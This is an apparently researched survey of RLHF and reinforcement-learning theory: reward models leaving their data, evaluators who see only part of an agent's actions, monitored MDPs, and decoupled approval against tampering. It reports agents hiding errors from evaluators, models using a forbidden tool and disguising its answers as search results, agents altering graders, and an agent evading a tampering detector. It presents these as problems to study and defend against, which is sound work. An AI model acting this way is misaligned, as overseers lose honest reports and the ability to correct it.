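- **The range of rewards.** With rewards between 0 and 1, the usual formula implies that people never prefer any answer more than 73% of the time. This assumption excludes the lopsided comparisons that cause the exponential growth. Wu and colleagues can even draw one answer in every pair from the starting model, which Chen and colleagues warn against.

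The greedy guarantee also contains an exponential factor, e^η. This is about 2.7 when η = 1, but developers commonly use penalty coefficients (1/η) between 0.01 and 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, that makes η at least 10 and the factor at least 22,000. The guarantee is then too loose to explain why greedy sampling works as well as it does in practice. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used η = 1 and six possible answers, greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism.

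*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) confirms that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and that optimism has the better one as the penalty weakens. The guarantee for greedy sampling doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep meeting cases that its earlier data did not settle, and which can be very large for flexible models. But the guarantee includes a factor of η × e^(2η), where η rises as the penalty weakens. This factor is about 7 when η = 1 and about 5 billion when η = 10.

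The need for new judgements also depends on how success is measured. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) measures only whether the learned rewards rank the best answer first. By that measure, the total loss from greedy training stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, provided the best answer always leads by some minimum margin. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers may therefore need fewer judgements than one who needs every probability to be right.

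### What improving coverage adds

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, policies that perform better also cover the best policy better. Without a penalty, a policy can perform nearly as well as the best one without covering it at all. For example, if the best policy always gives an answer worth 1, a policy that always gives an answer worth 0.98 has an infinite coverage coefficient because it never produces the better answer.

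Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, published in January 2026, work out how coverage changes during training. If the first batch of judgements is large enough, it produces a policy with better coverage, whose answers make the next batch more informative, and so on. Let C be the worst coverage coefficient that training might start with, and ε the error the developer will accept in the policy's settings. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the judgements needed are

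- **from the starting model only:** C / ε²
- **from each new policy in turn:** the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R² / ε²

where R now limits how far the best policy's settings can be from the starting model's. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900.

This result only partly settles the disagreement. Greedy sampling can learn quickly once coverage is adequate, but every batch must contain at least about C judgements, and C can grow exponentially with R. Deliberate exploration is therefore most useful at the start. Kim and colleagues propose a version that takes half of each batch from prompts and answers chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. It needs only two rounds, and the number of judgements it requires no longer depends on C. They also show that, under a slightly stronger assumption, developers using ordinary sampling can save judgements by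 making batches large at the beginning and end of training and smaller in between.

All these proofs assume that the learner can represent people's preferences exactly, or they add an error term when it cannot. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the learner cannot represent them exactly. If that is true of real reward models, they still need human judgements of later answers, even with good coverage early in training.

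### Signs that a reward model has left its data

The clearest sign that a reward model needs new human judgements is that its scores keep rising while people stop preferring the new answers. A developer can check for this by asking people to compare answers from the current policy and an earlier version, without telling them which is which.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking how often the reward model agrees with human judgements that it did not train on. The judgements should cover the current policy's answers. In the example of answer length, agreement would stay high on early answers but fall almost to zero on later ones. The test need not be large. With 400 pairs from each policy, a fall in agreement from 75% to 65% would be about three times its standard error.

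The reward model's confidence can also become misleading. Among pairs where it predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer one answer, people should choose that answer about 90% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the reward model is overstating the differences between answers, and training will exploit those errors.

Average scores can miss problems among the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from the trained and gold reward models. The distributions became less similar again at high KL divergence, even in later rounds when the average scores were close. Developers should therefore have people judge some of the answers with the most extreme scores, as well as a random sample.

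Two further checks need no new judgements. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and the importance weights show how many of the old judgements are still relevant to its answers. If 10,000 old comparisons are only as informative as 50 equally weighted ones, the reward model is mostly extrapolating. But there is no fixed KL divergence at which scores become unreliable. The collapse at about 200 occurred with one small policy and one small reward model, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often did not examine how much divergence a given set of judgements can support. A developer can estimate the limit for a particular reward model by collecting a small batch of judgements at several KL divergences and finding where the model's agreement with them begins to fall.

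## What happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the model did?

New judgements of the current model's work can still misdirect training if evaluators cannot see everything the model did. For example, someone reviewing a coding agent may read only the final report, which the agent wrote itself, and not the commands it ran. Collecting more judgements of this kind, or more recent ones, would not reveal those commands.

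### Training for apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when evaluators see only part of each trajectory, meaning everything that happens during one attempt at a task. A trajectory's true return is the total reward for what happened. An evaluator who doesn't know what happened considers each trajectory that could explain what they saw, and judges by the average:

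apparent return = Σ P(trajectory | what the evaluator saw) × true return of that trajectory

The probabilities are the evaluator's beliefs, which may be wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average apparent return. DPO has the same problem, since it learns from the same comparisons.

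In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log file. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another point if the installation fails. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

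The table gives average returns in two cases. In case A, the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In case B, it works 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return, case A | Apparent return, case A | True return, case B | Apparent return, case B |
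|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, logging errors is the best policy, but the evaluator rates hiding them higher. A hidden failure has a true return of −5. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped, which has a return of 1, and so estimates the return at −2. Training would produce honest logging if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

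In case B the evaluator is that suspicious, and training goes wrong in another way. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but if it does, the evaluator suspects it of hiding a failure. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator can then see from the log that the agent hid nothing.

### Overestimation and underestimation

For any trajectory, Lang and colleagues define

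overestimation error = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimation error = max(0, true return − apparent return)

Averaging over everything a policy does gives

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

Suppose training picks a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. By this equation, evaluators must overestimate the chosen policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better partly because evaluators overrate it more. They call the second overjustification, where the policy gives up true return and evaluators underrate it less. In case A, hiding errors loses 0.5 points of true return but adds 1.5 points of overestimation. In case B, the futile attempt loses 3.5 points of true return but removes 5.4 points of underestimation.

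Deceptive inflation can occur without the model intending to mislead. Overjustification can even leave the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

If evaluators knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average, so the policy's apparent return would equal its true return. Someone who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors would read a silent log as a failure. But the policy changes during training, so evaluators would have to keep relearning what a silent log means.

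### When a model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough

Developers who knew exactly how evaluators interpret what they see could try to infer the true returns from the judgements. This is possible in a second example from Lang and colleagues. An agent earns 1 point for installing Python and can then earn another 5 for installing NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so it looks the same as stopping early.

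Suppose the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success. Comparisons show that they value such a log at 1.5 points, and comparisons involving other logs show that they value stopping at 1 point. A successful installation must then be worth 6 points in total, because 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

The same approach fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the system can learn only the average value of the two cases from the evaluator's judgements. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the judgements exactly as well as 0 for an honest success and 20 for one with errors suppressed. A system that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors, even if it had a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited data.

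Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. Write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each thing they might see and a column for each trajectory. The ambiguity is every change G′ to the returns that satisfies

B × G′ = 0

and that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. The judgements determine the true return, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, only when the sole such change is zero.

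In tests with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were known, standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, while a version that modelled those beliefs found it in three. One of the three successes was luck because, according to the theory, more than one set of returns still fit the evaluator's judgements. In such cases, a set that fits every judgement can lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would. When only one set fits, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the recovered returns.

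Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of commands. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling their beliefs about the features that matter to them, which might include whether the tests passed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory using such features. Developers would still have to find out what each evaluator believes.

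### Hidden conduct in language models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on actual correctness. The imperfect reward led models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. Models rewarded only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, became more correct, but human approval of them rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, these models gave unconvincing explanations, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Evaluators can therefore underrate a model that has improved.

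In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training rewards an agent's results without checking how it got them. They gave three small language models a search tool for answering questions and a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. The table shows how often each model used the forbidden tool.

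| Model | Before training | Trained for task success alone | Further trained with a fixed monitor | Further trained with a monitor that also learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

Before training, the models answered between 16% and 33% of questions correctly without the forbidden tool. After training for task success alone, they answered none correctly without it. Some models also presented the forbidden tool's answers as ordinary search results in 5% to 15% of cases.

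Rare behaviour usually changes little in training, but here a behaviour that began in about one attempt in 1,000 came to appear in nearly all of them. A probable reason is that the forbidden tool works on almost any question. Training across many questions eventually samples an answer that uses the tool, and when that answer succeeds and the rest of its group fails, training strongly reinforces it.

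Training did not increase hidden misconduct in every model. In a role-playing task, agents had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a concealed motive when a user asked. Training raised the rate of deception from 88% to 93% in the Gemma model, but lowered it from 81% to 77% in the smaller Qwen model and from 69% to 31% in the larger Qwen model.

The monitor that learns reads the whole trajectory. It must quote evidence for any accusation, and a separate verifier model checks whether the quotation is real and supports the accusation. If the quotation passes both checks, the agent loses more than it could have gained by cheating. With this monitor, the models answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the forbidden tool. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, a 3-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well as an 8-billion-parameter one. When Li and colleagues removed the check that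 quotations were real, the verifier approved about half of the unfounded accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

These results support the prediction that training can reward conduct the evaluator doesn't see. They don't test the formula for apparent return, because the search task scores only answers and involves no human beliefs. The remedy depends on a complete record of what the agent did.

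### Rewards that the agent cannot always see

In Lang and colleagues' setting, the evaluator always gives a judgement, but it may be wrong. A monitored Markov decision process describes the opposite problem, where the agent sees only some of its rewards, but those it sees are correct. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, that determines whether the agent sees the reward. The reward counts even when the agent doesn't see it. For example, a robot's task stays the same when its supervisor goes home and nobody is there to score it.

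*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin at the far right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button that turns monitoring on, which loses the agent 1 point. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pressing the button first.

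An optimistic agent never uses monitoring to check what a coin is worth. Suppose the small coin is one step away and worth 1, the large coin is five steps away and worth 10, and each step reduces a coin's value to the agent by 10%. The agent starts by assuming that both coins are worth 10. It therefore values the near coin at 9 and the far one at 5.9, or at most 4.9 if it uses monitoring, which lowers its reward. It takes the near coin without seeing the reward, so it keeps its estimate and makes the same choice forever, getting 0.9 each time instead of 5.9.

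Optimism worked for the lender that favoured unfamiliar applicants because every loan showed whether the optimism was justified. In the corridor, that evidence comes only from an action that seems to waste a point, not from the action that looks best.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from the agent's estimates of reward:

1. Count how often the agent has tried each action in each state, treating "monitoring on" and "monitoring off" as different states.
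2. Choose the least-tried combination as a goal.
3. Divide the logarithm of the number of steps so far by the count for that goal. If the result is above a set threshold, head for the goal by the quickest route the agent has learned.
4. Otherwise, take the action with the highest estimated value.

With a threshold of 1, the agent aims to try everything about 7 times in its first 1,000 steps and about 14 times in its first million. It explores less often over time but never stops. The agent will press the button because it has seldom done so, regardless of what it believes about the coins. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if it can get from any state to any other and every reward is visible under some condition.

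The tests used small grid worlds where a large coin gave a reward of 1, a small one gave 0.1, and monitoring usually carried a penalty of 0.2 a step. Across 100 runs of each test, the method was the only one that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment and with every monitor. Optimism did very well when the agent saw every reward and its moves had predictable results, but it failed when the monitor hid coin rewards at random half the time.

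The method would be dangerous in many real settings because it repeatedly tries every action in every state. In one of the grids, this included walking into toxic clouds, each carrying a 10-point penalty. A company could not let a coding agent delete its customer database seven times to learn the value of that action.

### Why to assume the worst about rewards nobody can see

In some problems, the agent can never observe certain rewards, whatever it does. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) defines when a problem is solvable, unsolvable or hopeless. A problem is solvable if some policy is best under every set of rewards consistent with what the agent could ever observe, and unsolvable if no such policy exists. It is hopeless if every policy is best under at least one of those sets, as happens when the agent never sees any reward.

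A lender that can never see how loans to bankrupt applicants turn out can't learn whether to accept those applicants, so it can't fully solve its problem. It can still learn that turning away reliable salaried applicants is a mistake.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the unsolvable case with three paths. One leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. An optimistic agent would keep taking the third path because nothing could prove it wrong, while a pessimistic one would take the gold, the best result it can guarantee.

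Assuming the worst is the right choice for an agent that wants the best worst-case outcome, which is the standard used in worst-case comparisons of decision rules. But it can also make the agent miss good outcomes. For example, a lender that assumes the worst about bankrupt applicants will never lend to the many who would repay.

Pessimism also causes trouble if it starts too early, since the agent would avoid rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' method therefore spends some episodes looking for rewards it has never seen and the rest acting on what it knows, with pessimism about the unseen ones. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the method takes the chance of seeing it on the next attempt to be at most

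1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, this limit is 63% after three attempts and 1% after 300, which is close to the rule of three for clean audit samples. As the limit falls, the agent has less reason to keep looking.

The number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of the best worst-case policy has a proven upper limit proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest chance of seeing a reward, among rewards that are ever visible. If a monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times higher. In a simpler bandit problem, provably no method can avoid this dependence on ρ.

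The method beat Parisi and colleagues' on 43 of 48 benchmarks and performed about equally on the other five. In one test, the agent needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the best worst-case policy when Kazemipour and colleagues told it in advance how the monitor worked. The new method also did better in an environment where every reward was visible, so not all of its advantage came from handling hidden rewards.

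Their main test of invisible rewards also favoured pessimism. Every invisible reward was −10, the worst possible value, so assuming the worst was correct. The older method kept visiting the places with these rewards because it never revised its random first guesses about them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually have learned to avoid those places if its first guesses had been pessimistic.

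### Guessing from monitored places to unmonitored ones

Both methods count visits to each state. That isn't useful for a language model, which almost never has exactly the same conversation twice. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead trained a neural network to predict rewards. Their simulated robot waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid with more than 10¹⁸ possible states.

In the first test, the robot could view its reward at any step by giving up 0.2 points. With the reward network, it learned the task and then stopped viewing its rewards. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero kept viewing them at every step. One that ignored steps without a visible reward viewed its reward whenever it watered a plant.

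In the second test, the robot could observe rewards only in the left half of the room. This made the problem formally unsolvable, since the robot's observations could not rule out that watering plants on the right was harmful. The network generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right, and the robot watered the plants on both sides correctly.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half, where each watering carried a one-point penalty that the robot never saw. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants.

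To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten and trained the robot to do well according to the most pessimistic one. In another test with unfamiliar plants, the original robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often and still looked after the ordinary plants. This method works only if the networks' predictions differ in unfamiliar cases, and all 500 can make the same error.

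Even this robot differs greatly from a deployed AI agent. It has six actions besides asking for monitoring, and every reward it observes is correct. A language-model agent can take a practically unlimited range of actions, and its evaluators may not see some of them and may misjudge others.

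## Can feedback be given on actions the model did not take?

A coding agent that rewrites the program that grades it can get a high grade for doing so. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't correct this, because the agent's only score for rewriting the grader comes from the rewritten grader. One remedy is to carry out one action and ask for a judgement of a different one, so that an action can't affect its own score.

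### Approving actions instead of rewarding results

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent takes the action that it expects its overseer would rate highest after careful thought. The overseer can rate an action that nobody has taken. The rating accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent can consider one step at a time and has no reason to set up future rewards for itself. The drawback is that the agent relies on the overseer's judgement. A chess program of this kind would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves would win.

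*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses why ordinary rewards are so easy to corrupt. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot can observe the reward for being in the shower only while it is there, so it never sees evidence against that reading. The paper also proves that no agent can do well without some assumption about which readings are wrong. Without one, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reading for baking cakes is faulty.

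"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" defines decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward for another. For example, a robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most q states give false readings, the agent can work out the true reward for any state whose reward it can observe from more than 2q states, because the correct readings outnumber the false ones. If q = 2, for instance, observing the reward from five states is enough.

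One vantage point is enough if the designers have ensured it is reliable. Everitt and colleagues therefore favour a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation, perhaps back in the laboratory. These results mainly concern faulty sensors and do not protect against a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere.

### Drawing two actions and judging only one

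Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, combined approval with decoupling. Their method repeats these steps, where π is the current policy and θ its adjustable settings:

1. Observe the situation, s.
2. Draw an action a from π and carry it out.
3. Draw a second action k from π, independently of a, and ask a judge how good k would be in situation s.
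4. Receive the score δ(k) + c(a), where δ(k) is the judge's real approval of k and c(a) is any distortion that a caused.
5. Change θ by α × [δ(k) + c(a)] × ∇ log π(k), where α is a small step size.

The last factor, ∇ log π(k), is the score function, the direction in which to change the settings to make k more likely. Ordinary training on approval uses the same update, but the feedback is always about the action the model carried out, so k = a.

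The distortion cancels on average. Since a and k are independent, the average update is α times

E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c(a)] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The score function ∇ log π(k) equals ∇π(k) / π(k), so its average is

Σ π(k) × ∇π(k) / π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the settings are, so the second term is zero, however large the distortion. The first term is the update that undistorted scores would give. In ordinary training, the average doesn't split in two, because the distortion and the score function depend on the same action. The proof doesn't require the judge to recognise tampering.

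### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug, which has a true approval of 1, or alter its grader, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score recorded. These numbers come from an example by Uesato and colleagues. The agent starts by choosing each action half the time, and a single setting, z, controls how likely it is to alter the grader. At this starting point, the score function for z is +0.5 when the judged action is altering the grader and −0.5 when it is fixing the bug.

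In ordinary training, altering the grader scores 10 and fixing the bug scores 1. The average push on z is (10 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) / 2 = +2.25, so the agent learns to alter the grader. In decoupled training, there are four equally likely cases:

| Action carried out | Action judged | Score received | Push on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | Fix the bug | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fix the bug | Alter the grader | 0 | 0 |
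| Alter the grader | Fix the bug | 11 | −5.5 |
| Alter the grader | Alter the grader | 10 | +5 |

The average update is −0.25, the same as it would be if the grader could not be altered. But the distortion still adds noise. A single update is typically about 15 times as large as this average, so the agent needs hundreds of updates before the right direction becomes clear.

Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The agent chose the honest action at least 80% of the time in 95 runs with the decoupled method, and in none with ordinary training on approval. In the other five decoupled runs, the agent was so likely to tamper at the start that it rarely tried anything else.

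They also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and found that it can favour the wrong action. Suppose the agent alters the grader 90% of the time in one period and 10% of the time in another. Most questions about altering the grader then arise in the first period, when most scores are inflated. The average inflation is 8.2 points for those questions and 1.8 for questions about fixing the bug. Fixing the bug is worth 1 point more before inflation, but altering the grader still scores higher, at 8.2 against 2.8. Dividing each update by the probability of the question corrects this, as weighting did for the lender's lottery. Both averages then include 5 points of inflation, and fixing the bug scores higher, at 6 against 5. With this correction, Q-learning favoured the honest action at least 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without it.

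### Experiments in REALab

REALab is a simulated 3D world for studying tampering. It stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then opens a door to reach a large apple worth 10. A neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human judge, and its feedback included no deliberate penalty for tampering.

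| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
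| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions with the blocks. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval rather than decoupling. An agent that considers only its next step won't cross the room to reach the blocks, though it will throw one it happens to pass. The approval-trained agents also benefited from a judge that had already learned the task from the true rewards.

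When the researchers tested the detector on a separate agent trained on ordinary rewards, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, the judge did penalise tampering, and decoupling brought no clear benefit. Both policy-gradient agents tampered in 1% of episodes, and the one without decoupling had a slightly higher return (14.4 against 13.7). The REALab results are averages of only two training runs per method. In a test on 1,000 small random environments, the decoupled policy-gradient method reached at least 80% of the judge's own return in every environment, while ordinary training on approval did so in 35% of them.

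### When the distortion favours particular actions

The proof assumes that an action distorts the score by the same amount whichever action the judge is asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score when the judge is asked about them.

Suppose the coding agent alters its grader so that it adds 10 points to the score for "alter the grader" and to no other score. If the agent does this with probability p, then altering the grader gets an average score of 10p when the grader is asked about it, and fixing the bug gets 1. Decoupled training therefore still discourages tampering when p is below 10%, but encourages it above that. If the bonus were 1,000 points, the threshold would be 0.1%. Ordinary training would encourage tampering at any starting probability, so decoupling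 still helps if the agent rarely tampers to begin with.

Tampering can also replace every score with the same number. Decoupled training would still push the agent in the right direction, but more weakly, because the replaced scores contain no information. If the agent always tampered, it would learn nothing.

An assistant that puts its user in a generous mood may raise all ratings about equally, which would satisfy the assumption. One that persuades its user to prefer flattery violates it, because only flattering answers get higher ratings, and decoupling does not remove that advantage.

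### What the judge has to foresee

A judge who rates an action after it happens can look at the results. With decoupled approval, the judge has to predict what would have happened, which may be difficult for a long series of computer commands. A developer could run the queried commands in a disposable copy of the system and show the judge the results, but those commands could then tamper with what the judge sees.

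Uesato and colleagues suggest asking people about larger steps, such as where a robot should go instead of how much power each motor should get. These are easier to judge, but a single large step also leaves more room for tampering. They also suggest having AI systems help the judge. Their experiments don't show whether people could give this feedback, since the simulated judge was accurate and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps.

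An overseer can ask a judge about dangerous actions, such as deleting a customer database, without letting the agent try them. Drawing the questions from the agent's own policy loses much of this advantage, because the judge is then rarely asked about actions the agent rarely takes. The Q-learning version therefore keeps asking about random actions at some minimum rate, even after the agent has almost stopped acting randomly.

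### Sending a random fraction of decisions to a person

Asking for a judgement at every step takes a lot of people's time. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests consulting a person on a tiny random fraction of decisions, perhaps 0.001%. For every decision, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. A system that made 10 million decisions a day would need about 100 reviews a day, so the reviewers could spend hours on each.

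*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, explains what the randomness achieves. The cases to label are chosen after the system has made its decision, and the system can't predict which ones they will be. The labelled cases are therefore a random sample of the cases the system faces. This removes the bias that arises when a lender learns only from the people it accepted. It also keeps the training data up to date as new kinds of cases appear.

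Random selection alone doesn't stop an action from influencing its own rating. Christiano allows the reviewer to give feedback long after the decision, and by then the action may have altered the records or misled the reviewer. Holding back the selected actions until the reviewer has rated them would prevent this, and the total delay would be small because there are so few reviews. The reviewer would then have to predict the consequences, as in decoupled approval.

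Rare failures also remain a problem, because so few random reviews will almost certainly miss them. The system has to recognise them from its general knowledge of what people object to. For example, Christiano notes that someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that dropping them would be unwelcome.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply a similar idea to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts may learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the forecast. At all other times, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. If F is the outcome and o the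 forecast, the reward can be

I × [−(F − o)²]

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The best forecast is then the average outcome in a world where nobody reads it.

They tested this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle trained on published forecasts could settle at 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate, but only because it caused the profit it predicted. The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but its forecasts are wrong once people read them.

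Hiding the answer doesn't guarantee that there will be an outcome to score it against. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Similarly, a lender that refuses an applicant can't check a hidden forecast about whether they would have repaid, so it would still need to make some loans at random.

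If an oracle's answer is hidden, no one may put the same question to a second oracle either, because the first would then learn to predict a world shaped by the second's answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates a hidden answer with a case chosen for training in Christiano's scheme. A commenter on that post warns that if several groups run separate oracles and hide answers at different times, each oracle learns from outcomes that the others' published forecasts have influenced. The post itself warns that training may produce a system that performs well on the hidden cases but has some other aim.

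| Design | Bias it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | An action's effect on its own score, if the distortion is the same for every question | Distortions that favour particular actions; mistaken judges; actions that seldom come up |
| Random human review | Differences between labelled and unlabelled cases | Rare failures; influence on the reviewer, unless the action waits for the rating |
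| Counterfactual oracle | A forecast's effect on the outcome used to score it | Outcomes that exist only if somebody acts; the influence of other oracles |

### Use with language models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. *DeepInnovator* (2026) uses the word "decoupled" in a different sense: one model suggests improvements to a research idea and a separate model scores the revised version. This is meant to stop the agent from earning a higher score by echoing the suggestions, but the score still applies to the text the agent produced. *MONA* (2025) cites Uesato and colleagues and combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, the combination that accounted for most of the improvement in REALab.

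A developer could try decoupled approval on a coding agent by sampling two possible next commands, running one and asking a judge to rate the other. This would address commands that tamper with the grader or the records, but not answers that mislead their reader, because the judge has to read an answer to rate it. A persuasive but wrong answer can therefore raise its own score even if the agent takes a different action.
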